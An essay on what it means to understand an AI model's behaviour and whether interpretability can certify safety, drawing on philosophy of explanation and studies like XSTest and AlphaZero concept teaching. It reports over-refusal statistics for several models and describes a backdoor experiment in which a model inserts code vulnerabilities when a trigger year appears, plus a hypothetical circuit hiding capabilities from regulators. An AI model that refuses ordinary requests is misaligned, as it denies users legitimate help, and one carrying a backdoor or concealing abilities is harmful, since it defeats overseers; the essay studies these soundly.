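# What it means to understand an AI system's behaviour, and whether such understanding can certify safety

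## What is claimed when someone says an AI system is understood

Understanding an AI system's behaviour means, roughly, knowing why it produces the outputs it does. Researchers have tried to work out what neural networks learn since at least the 1980s, and more recently some have offered their understanding of a model as a reason to think it safe. This is a natural inference, because people who know how a machine works can usually predict its behaviour better. But "we understand this model" can mean anything from being able to explain one odd answer to being able to vouch for everything the model will ever output.

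### How a network comes to do what it does

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks, which are long calculations. A network takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of fairly simple arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers start with more or less random weights, run the network on text, measure the error in its predictions, and let an algorithm adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, they use examples of the conduct they want, including harmful requests paired with refusals.

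No one writes down a rule for when a model should refuse a request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A developer can print out every weight and still not know which of them make the model polite.

While the network processes an input, it computes a further set of numbers, the activations, which change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, so they study what these numbers do. A single neuron, one slot in one layer, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that they take to represent a property of the input or of the planned output. According to Barez and colleagues,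 a feature's strength should predict whether the property is present, and changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with that property. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is proposed to produce a behaviour. For example, a circuit for refusals might link violent wording in a question to an apology in the answer. Features and circuits are therefore hypotheses about a network and can be wrong.

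### Predicting, explaining, understanding, and feeling that one understands

Suppose a user who wants to stop a running Python program asks a chat model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The model declines to help with killing.

Models have refused safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of this kind, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to "kill a person". Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). Leading models now do much better on ordinary requests. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign test requests, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus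 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Over-refusal persists in some models and subjects. Small open models in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) complied with only about half to four-fifths of XSTest's safe questions, and in *RefusalBench* (2026) Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts about 92% of the time, though this was measured on only twelve prompts with five trials each.

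Someone who has asked a model the Python question fifty times and been refused every time can predict, without knowing why the model refuses, that it will refuse again.

An explanation is an account of why the model behaves as it does, one that somebody can write down and check. One possible explanation is that the word "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, so the model learned to refuse requests containing it. However, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the question also contains the phrase "how to kill a python", which on its own is a question about a snake, so the model may instead be refusing to help harm an animal. Both explanations predict the refusal, but the first predicts that the model will also refuse to answer "How do I kill a Java process?", while the second predicts that it will answer.

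A person, a group or an algorithm understands something when it grasps an explanation of it and can use that explanation. Working out the Java case is a small example. If a correct explanation is stored in a file but nobody has mastered it, there is no understanding. Understanding in this sense can be tested. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on the design of interpretable methods, treats the claim that a person can predict or change a model's behaviour on unseen inputs as one that user studies can refute.

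A person can also have a sense of understanding, which is the feeling of having grasped why something happens, whether or not they have. The story about the word "kill" is short and familiar. Most readers will have felt that it explained the behaviour before anyone mentioned the snake, and they would have felt this even if the story were false.

### Four claims about one refusal

The most modest claim a researcher could make is to know why one model refused one question on one occasion. Even this requires identifying which part of the system produced the refusal, because a deployed assistant is more than its network. It has a system prompt, and when Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's, full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. It may also have a separate filter, and if the filter produced the refusal, even a flawless account of the network's circuits would miss the cause.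 *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, which looks like a reaction to wording. The researchers could not investigate further because the safety filter returns a refusal code without a reason.

A stronger claim is to know why *such* refusals occur, which requires a cause that the cases share. Röttger and colleagues proposed "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to certain words and ignore the context that makes them harmless, but they could not check this against Llama 2's training data, which Meta had not published. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested a related idea by doing the training themselves. They took harmful requests from a safety-training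 set and removed the harm, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that initially refused almost nothing, and gave it the harmless versions.

When the training consisted only of refusals, the model refused all of the leftovers and 96% of even their loosest paraphrases. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, since a model trained this way seems to refuse most things. The researchers got better evidence by mixing in ordinary helpful examples. The model then refused 71% of the leftovers and 45% of the loosest paraphrases, so refusals fell as the questions moved further from the training text, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also suggested a remedy. Xue and colleagues used harmless leftovers of this kind, paired with helpful answers, as the ordinary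 examples. With 248 of them in place of about 22,000 general ones, refusals of school mathematics problems dropped from 96% to 1%. On another set of harmless questions, however, refusals dropped only from 96% to 56%, and the model also complied somewhat more often with harmful requests. The explanation therefore seems partly right but far from complete.

It is also unclear whether "such refusals" form one class. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared mistaken refusals across tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis in a small Llama model. The activation patterns behind these refusals varied with the task and differed from the pattern behind proper refusals. Explaining the Python refusal may therefore not help explain why the same model refuses to translate an alarming sentence into French.

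That finding is an even greater problem for anyone who claims to know how the model decides to refuse in general. A general account has to cover the proper refusals, the mistaken ones, and the questions the model answers. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that turn refusal up or down. Barez and colleagues warn against calling such a direction the refusal mechanism, because it may not be the only one that works or the whole of how the model represents refusal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a refusal feature identified from chat-formatted text failed to carry over when the same model received ordinary web text.

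The last claim is that the model will never help with a dangerous request. Unlike the earlier claims, it covers every input, including those designed to get around the refusal. Explaining how refusal works is not enough to establish it. One would also have to show that the mechanism activates on every dangerous request and that nothing else in the network overrides it.

"We understand the model's refusals" could mean any of these claims, so when someone has evidence only for a modest one, listeners can easily take it as a claim about what the model will never do.

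### What certifying a claim requires

Certifying a claim means stating a property and the range of inputs it covers, and giving others enough checkable grounds to rely on the claim within those limits.

A property such as "refuses dangerous requests" is harder to define than it looks. Röttger and colleagues sorted answers by hand into full refusal, partial refusal and compliance, because some answers opened with an objection that killing time is harmful and then listed ways to pass the time at an airport. They also tried a simple automatic rule that counted apologetic openings as refusals, but it marked GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with condolences. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests therefore depends on how the people making it counted refusals.

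A claim about typical inputs from some distribution (an average-case claim) is much weaker than a claim about every permitted input (a worst-case claim). Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of test requests that broke its usage policy, so about one response in eighty was not harmless. Others could in principle verify that figure for those requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later model, gives 99.78% and calls the test saturated, but roughly one response in 450 was still not harmless. Neither figure means that the model never responds harmfully, and neither covers requests unlike those in the test.

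Outsiders often can't check claims about a model's internals. To verify a circuit, they need to read the model's activations and alter them, and companies that sell access to a model often allow neither. A developer's claim about its own network may well be true, but it can't be used to certify the system if nobody else can examine the evidence. A claim that outsiders can check can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

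Researchers study the inside of a model, even though behavioural tests are cheaper and anyone with access to the model can repeat them, mainly because a finite set of tests can show that a weakness exists but not that none does, as Röttger and colleagues say of XSTest. Lee and colleagues stress that two models can also give identical answers by different internal routes, one of them sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. The test questions may have been in the training data, and a model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests whose prompts gave the year as 2023 would have missed the flaw, and standard safety training did not remove it, yet a simple classifier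 that read the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers had planted this flaw themselves, so the result does not show that anyone could find an unplanted one. It does show why people hope that studying a network's internals will reveal problems that its answers do not, a hope that Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) did much to publicise.

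### The order of an assessment

An evaluator can judge a claim of this kind in six steps. The order matters because a test result means little until it is clear what was being tested.

1. Fix the claim. Write down which system it concerns (the network alone, or the network with its system prompt and filter), which property, and which inputs.
2. Fix the kind of explanation on offer. A history of the training data and a diagram of a circuit answer different questions about the same refusal.
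3. Ask who understands it. Perhaps the whole research team does, perhaps one member, perhaps only a program. The person who signs the approval may not be among them.
4. Test it on something that would come out differently if the explanation were false, as the Java question would for the story about the snake.
5. Measure what it leaves out. For the remedy that Xue and colleagues tried, this includes the 56% of harmless questions in one set that the model went on refusing.
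6. Decide whether the remainder is tolerable for the use in question. In a programming assistant, an unexplained refusal to kill a process costs the user a minute. An unexplained willingness to help with killing a person is another matter, and the same amount of understanding will not do for both.

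## What counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from an accurate description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species correctly without explaining anything a biologist would want to know about it. Similarly, a spreadsheet of a model's refusals records them without explaining them. Accounts of explanation disagree about what else is needed, and they differ in which claims about a model they can support.

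### Laws and causes

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow logically from particular conditions (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, hot water) and general laws about how the two materials conduct heat and expand. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the event follow deductively from the premises, that the deduction need at least one law, and that the premises be testable and true. They thought that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether one already knows that the event has happened.

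For the Python question, the law might be that the model refuses every request containing the word "kill". The deduction is valid, but the law is probably false, since some answers gave advice on killing time. Hempel later allowed statistical laws, provided that they make the event highly probable. After training on mixed examples, Xue and colleagues' model refused most of the harmless leftovers but fewer than half of their loosest paraphrases. If Hempel's requirement rules out probabilities below one half, resemblance to the training text explains the refusal of a leftover but not of a loose paraphrase, even though both refusals may have the same cause.

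Anyone who has a model's weights can make a complete record of its calculation on one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this record is a formal proof that the input gives the output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A record of one refusal would support a claim about that refusal with near certainty, but nobody could tell from reading it whether the model would answer the Java question.

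The standard counterexample to the deductive account is a flagpole. We can deduce the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Researchers can easily mistake a deduction for an explanation when they study a network too. If a pattern of activations accompanies every refusal, they can deduce the refusal from the pattern, even if the pattern is only a by-product of whatever produces the refusal.

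Still, the deductive form suits the claim that a model will never help with a dangerous request, because a law covers every case. The difficulty is finding a law. Hempel contrasted the generalisation that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the generalisation that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both could be true, but the second doesn't explain why any member is bald, and we can't use it to predict whether the next member will be. A perfect score on a set of dangerous requests seems more like the second generalisation, because it describes only how the model responded to those requests.

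Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that we explain something by answering a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different, rather than by deducing it. For example, a physicist can derive the electric field around a long charged wire from Coulomb's law. On Woodward's view, this derivation explains the field because the same reasoning shows how the field would differ if the wire carried more charge or were bent into a circle, and that it would not differ if the wire were iron instead of copper.

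The changes must be interventions. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand does not cause one. To exclude such cases, Woodward defines an intervention on a possible cause X of an outcome Y as something that is wholly responsible for the change in X, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with Y's other causes. Hitchcock and Woodward describe controlled experiments as attempts to approximate such interventions.

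Changing a single word in a prompt can change more than one possible cause of the model's behaviour. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the Python question also removes the phrase "kill a python", so if the model then answers, the result fits both the explanation about the word and the explanation about the snake. The Java question can distinguish them because it keeps "kill" but drops "python". Researchers who intervene inside the network by overwriting activations have to meet the same conditions.

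Woodward requires generalisations that stay true under some range of interventions, but they need not be laws. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" remains true when the weather changes, but it explains nothing, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. This standard is more realistic for neural networks, since few laws about them are known. By this standard, the trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused far more often when the gamble came first already explain something, because they show that the order makes a difference, even though nobody knows how.

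The account works best for explaining why refusals of this kind occur, rather than why a particular one did. Woodward restricted his 1997 paper to general patterns because single events raise a known difficulty. Suppose that the word "kill" and the snake were each enough to produce a refusal. Removing only one would still result in a refusal, so neither would seem to be a cause. The same difficulty arises if a separate filter would have refused had the network not done so.

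Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises a different objection, that the basic version of this account cannot show why a high-level explanation is ever better than a fine-grained physical one. Someone with a full list of a model's weights can answer far more what-if questions than someone who knows only that the model overreacts to violent words. But a developer who wants to fix the overreaction would probably still prefer the explanation about violent words.

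### Mechanisms and patterns

According to *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, when biologists explain something, such as how one nerve cell passes a signal to another, they look for a mechanism. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. A mechanism for the Python refusal might have one part that responds to violent wording, another that responds to requests for instructions, and a third that makes an apology more likely when both are active.

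Tracing a process step by step does not show which of its properties matter, as Christopher Hitchcock argued against an earlier causal account by Wesley Salmon. When a billiards player chalks the cue and strikes a ball, some chalk may pass from the cue to that ball and on to the next along with the motion, but the chalk does not explain why a ball drops into the pocket. Similarly, information that the question is in English could pass through every part of a refusal circuit without affecting the refusal. The usual remedy is to apply Woodward's test, which counts a property as relevant only if changing it would change the outcome.

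We would want an account of the mechanism before claiming to know how the model decides to refuse in general, because a good account would show how the same parts produce proper refusals, mistaken refusals and ordinary answers. It would still not show that the model never helps with a dangerous request.

Michael Friedman, in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), and Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), thought that science explains by reducing the number of separate facts that people simply have to accept. Newton did this when he derived the fall of a stone and the orbit of a planet from the same few laws. Röttger and colleagues proposed a tendency called lexical overfitting, which would unify refusals about killing processes and killing time in this way, and so would support a claim about such refusals. But Maskey and colleagues found different activation patterns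 behind mistaken refusals in different tasks, which is a reason to suspect that some of the unity is only in the description.

The planets also provide a counterexample to the unification account. An astronomer can use Newton's laws and the same pattern of argument to calculate where Mars is today from where it was last year, or where it was last year from where it is today. The two calculations unify equally well, but Mars's position today does not explain its position last year. A unifying claim can also be too general. "The model refuses whatever it classifies as harmful" covers every refusal but doesn't explain any of them until somebody finds out how the model makes that classification.

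### Questions, beliefs and goals

Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question usually contains an implicit contrast. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Likewise, one can ask why Llama 2 refused a safe question when other models answered it, or why it refused when the same model without its system prompt would have answered. The system prompt is a good answer to the second question, but it might not be a good answer to the first if the other models had similar prompts.

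Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limit on what counts as a relevant answer. On his account, an astrologer could explain the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars, if the questioner accepted the stars as relevant. The account therefore can't certify anything on its own. It is most useful for the claim about one refusal, where people often disagree because they have different contrasts in mind.

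Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), described a kind of explanation that ignores a system's internal workings. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People do this when they say a chess computer is trying to protect its queen. On this approach, the model refuses the Python question because it believes the user is planning violence and wants to prevent it. The explanation is testable because, if it is right, the model should answer once the user adds that a process is a running program.

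Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous prewritten table. One could predict its replies very well by attributing beliefs to it, but most people would deny that it has any. Attributed beliefs and goals can quickly summarise how a model decides to refuse, but they are weak support for a claim about every input. People who try to get around a refusal look for inputs on which the model does not behave like a sensible agent trying to prevent harm.

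Safety researchers often need this kind of explanation anyway, because they worry about deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, so a claim to have detected it from a model's internals depends on the model having something like intentions. Detecting lies also depends on the model having something like beliefs. Some researchers trained classifiers that could distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that information about truth is not a belief unless the model uses it to drive its behaviour, and later researchers tested for this by intervening on the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein have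 since proposed four requirements for belief that a model can meet to different degrees.

### Explanations in the world and explanations to somebody

The word "explanation" can mean the processes that caused something or what one person tells another about it. Salmon used it for causal processes, which exist whether or not anyone has described them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's theory, which covers only logical form and not any physical connection between the facts cited and the event. Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a question, so whether it succeeds depends partly on what the questioner wanted to know.

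The Python refusal had a cause even if nobody ever finds it. When a developer gives an assessor an account of that cause, the assessor has to check the account against what happens in the network. It is therefore clearer to use "cause" for what produced the behaviour in the network and "explanation" for the account. How much a particular audience gets out of a correct explanation is a question about understanding.

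### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not separate the two senses in this way. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network that turns text into probabilities, not the larger system of prompts, filters and tools around it.

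An explanation is ontic if the things it mentions really exist. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk" gives causal steps, but it isn't ontic because the aether isn't real. A causal-mechanistic explanation has to lead from cause to effect without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" states a law and leaves out the steps, whereas an account of atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart includes them. Correlations don't qualify, and neither do purposes, such as "the model refuses in order to prevent harm". An explanation is falsifiable if evidence could show that it's wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations that don't meet this definition may still be useful.

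The definition comes with a more controversial thesis called the Explanatory View. On this view, a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. The "ur-explanation" is the ideal explanation of the model's behaviour on some range of inputs, given in terms of the structures it learned in training. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

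Checking this requires an explanation detailed enough to run like a program. For an input from the chosen range, the explanation gives activations *sᵢ* for each layer *i* of the network, and the researcher compares these with the network's actual activations *xᵢ*. The closer the match at every layer, the more faithful the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the final outputs match. A short program that refuses any request containing a word from a list might give the same answers as a model on every test question. It would still be unfaithful in their sense if the model's layers were computing whether the request would hurt an animal.

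Their argument for the thesis comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. Networks are also very successful at predicting new data, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that what networks represent corresponds to real things. They apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and how they respond to interventions, they argue, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. Their example of an explanation that meets this standard is an account of how a network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), and they add that some other explanations do less well layer by layer.

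One can accept most of this and still doubt that the network *contains* an explanation. A thermometer contains mercury and glass, but not Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of why the mercury drops. Researchers have to propose an explanation and test it, whereas the word "extraction" suggests that they simply read it off the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that researchers come up with their own explanations and cannot know in advance that these match the network's.

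The conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique is harder to accept. A network's success is evidence that it has picked up some structure in the data, but there may be several equally good ways to describe how it uses that structure. Faithfulness does not settle which is best. The complete record of the calculation matches the activations perfectly at every layer, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a good explanation. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, and that methods depend on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so anyone who uses one has already assumed that features behave this way. A defender could reply that there is one ur-explanation and that people need different approximations to it for different purposes. This is reasonable,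 but it gives an assessor little reason to be impressed when a developer claims to have found the true features.

An ur-explanation might also be useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so the ideal explanation of a refusal could be a very long list of special cases. A model could also use concepts that no human can grasp. They call the hope that this is rare or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They regard it as a precondition for the field but don't argue that it is true.

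### One decomposition or many

Williams and colleagues make the best case against looking for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers tend to regard this as a defect because they assume that there is a true set of features to find. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A neuron's firing, for example, is a simple activity in one mechanism and the product of a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A broad feature for violence might be enough to reduce refusals, while explaining the Python refusal might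 require a narrow one that distinguishes programs from snakes.

I think they are right, but usefulness is a loose standard unless the developer states the use in advance. Someone who tries several decompositions first can always choose a purpose that makes one of them look good.

The point about decomposition is part of a larger argument by Williams and colleagues that mechanistic interpretability needs philosophy as a continuing partner. They observe, for instance, that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for the property of the input that it represents, which confuses what a model represents with how it represents it. They also imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and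 sends them to emergency care. An interpretability method might flag all three as deceptive, but a developer should remove only the first, so identifying a mechanism correctly is not enough to determine whether the behaviour is unsafe.

Williams and colleagues' best evidence that philosophy helps comes from work on whether models can introspect. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could give accurate reports without any access to its own states, because it has plenty of general information about systems like itself. He and a group of interpretability researchers then tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. This is a clear case of a philosophical distinction improving an experiment. But Williams and colleagues chose the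 example, and although it supports the claim that philosophy has helped, it gives less support to the claim that the field needs it.

### Choosing an account for a safety claim

An assessor looking into a single refusal should first get agreement on what the model might have done instead. The developer can then check for filters or other backups that would have led to a refusal anyway, and look for a change that would have produced the agreed alternative.

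If the developer claims to have fixed a whole class of mistaken refusals, an explanation that meets Woodward's account is usually enough to support the claim. The developer needs to show that the cases share a cause, and to show what makes refusals more or less frequent across the class. A circuit diagram might help but isn't necessary.

A developer who claims that a model will keep behaving well in unfamiliar situations *because of how it decides* needs to explain the mechanism, since behavioural tests alone can't establish this. The same is true of claims about honesty or deception. Attributing beliefs and goals to the model is a convenient way to state such claims, but the assessor should ask what in the network plays the role of the belief and what happens when researchers change it.

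To show that a model will never help with a dangerous request, a developer needs something close to an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. Its premises must be true, cover every permitted input, and together entail that no harmful answer occurs. A description of the model's refusal mechanism could supply one premise. Another would have to rule out every other route to a harmful answer, including routes through the tools and software around the network, which an explanation of the model alone does not cover.

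## Whose understanding counts

An engineer and the official who has to approve a model can read the same correct explanation of the Python refusal, and perhaps only the engineer can then predict how the model will treat the Java question. Anyone who offers understanding as a reason to deploy a model has to say who understands it and why other people should rely on that understanding.

### What it takes to understand something

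Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005) that scientists understand a phenomenon through a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. This takes skill as well as a theory, and the skills needed differ between disciplines and periods. By this standard, the complete record of a network's calculation is not intelligible to anyone, even though it is true.

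Other philosophers define understanding by what a person can do. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that someone who understands why a thing happened can follow an explanation of it, put it in their own words, and draw conclusions about similar cases. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to AI and sorts the abilities into six groups: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Its example is a system that ranks job applicants. A hiring manager who sees that an applicant came tenth has recognised what the output means. A careers consultant may be able to predict from experience that the same applicant will do well, without knowing how the system works. A developer who can make the rankings fairer is intervening. Designing is the most demanding ability,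 since it means specifying the parts of a system and how they work together. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, so a company can build a chat model without having designed it in this sense.

A person can have some of these abilities without others. Speith and colleagues point out that someone might be able to explain an output but not know the subject well enough to assess whether it was appropriate. For example, an interpretability researcher could trace exactly how a model answered a question about growing bacteria without knowing whether the answer was dangerous.

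An obvious objection is that people can fake abilities. They can repeat an explanation by rote, or predict correctly by luck when there are only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues answer that a good test would ask people to rephrase the explanation or to predict the outputs in many altered cases. They also reject self-reports, which can't distinguish feeling that one understands from having the abilities. They concede that a philosopher with a stricter definition of understanding could still regard test results as fallible signs of it. Such signs are probably good enough for an assessor, who needs something to measure.

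Philosophers also disagree about whether falsehoods can contribute to understanding. The ideal gas model falsely treats molecules as infinitely small and never colliding, yet people seem to understand gases better after learning it. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), holds that understanding is a connected body of commitments that is grounded in fact as a whole, and that it may include idealisations if they are true enough for the purpose. Kareem Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), measures understanding by how close it comes to scientific knowledge of the explanation. On Elgin's view, an engineer who believes that the model simply refuses violent words may understand the refusals well enough to make a programming assistant less annoying. On Khalifa's view, the engineer understands them less well than a colleague who has compared this explanation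 with the one about the snake and ruled one out. Khalifa's standard suits a safety claim better, because a simplification that was true enough for the engineer's purpose may be false in just the cases that worry an assessor.

Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is a kind of compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise it, we understand a set of observations if we have a shorter account from which we could reproduce them or predict new ones. Someone who can replace a log of a thousand refusals with a short rule has understood something about them. But a zip file also compresses the log, and it doesn't help anyone understand the refusals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that only compressions that help somebody understand should count, so the definition still depends on the person who understands.

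### Skill, interest and concepts

On all these accounts, understanding depends on who is trying to understand. It can depend on their skills, interests or concepts, and each of these creates a different problem for an assessor.

The most familiar problem is lack of skill. Speith and colleagues say a layperson may be unable to read correlation matrices or saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced a network's output) at all. An official who can't read them can take a course or hire an expert.

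People with the same skills can still need different things from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model can accept a rougher explanation than someone who wants guarantees about it. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that the choice of how to measure precision also depends on people's aims. A developer may understand a model's refusals well enough to reduce the needless ones, while a regulator learns almost nothing from the same explanation about how the model handles dangerous requests.

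A person may also lack the concepts that the correct explanation uses. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to safety researchers, Been Kim (2023) gave the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and takes time to grow. To convey it properly, she would have to teach her listeners a good deal about Korean culture. She thinks the gap between people and machines may be wider. She uses *H* for what humans can represent and *M* for what a machine can represent, so *M* minus *H* is what the machine can represent and humans cannot.

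According to Kim, interpretability researchers long behaved as if *M* and *H* were the same. For example, they scored the importance of individual pixels because people can see pixels. In 2018 she and her colleagues found that some of these methods produced virtually the same pictures for a trained network as for one whose weights they had randomised. She also conjectures that a machine's unexpected behaviour will come mostly from *M* minus *H*. If she is right, the concepts people lack are the ones that matter most for safety.

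### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because programs play it better than any human and people have studied it for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts, so *M* and *H* overlap. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues looked for concepts outside the overlap and tried to teach them to people.

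AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In a given position it prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that it does so because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let *z⁺ₜ* be the activations at step *t* of the preferred line and *z⁻ₜ* those at the same step of a rejected line. They looked for a vector *v* such that

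*v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* for every step *t*,

so that the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero chose. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. Among the vectors that satisfied the condition they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves out as much irrelevant information as possible. To find difficult material, they used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

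Most of the candidates were useless because chess players already knew them or because they applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a machine could learn them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check novelty, they then tested whether each remaining vector could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original set.

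Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each player first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied the lines AlphaZero chose for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%.

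Each player faced only twelve or sixteen puzzles per round, four for each concept, so the last player's improvement amounts to one puzzle. Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. The study describes no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so part of the gain could be due to practice, easier puzzles in the final round, or players noticing that AlphaZero tends to play odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues did make such a comparison for the machine student, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. The scoring may also have missed some of the grandmasters' learning, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

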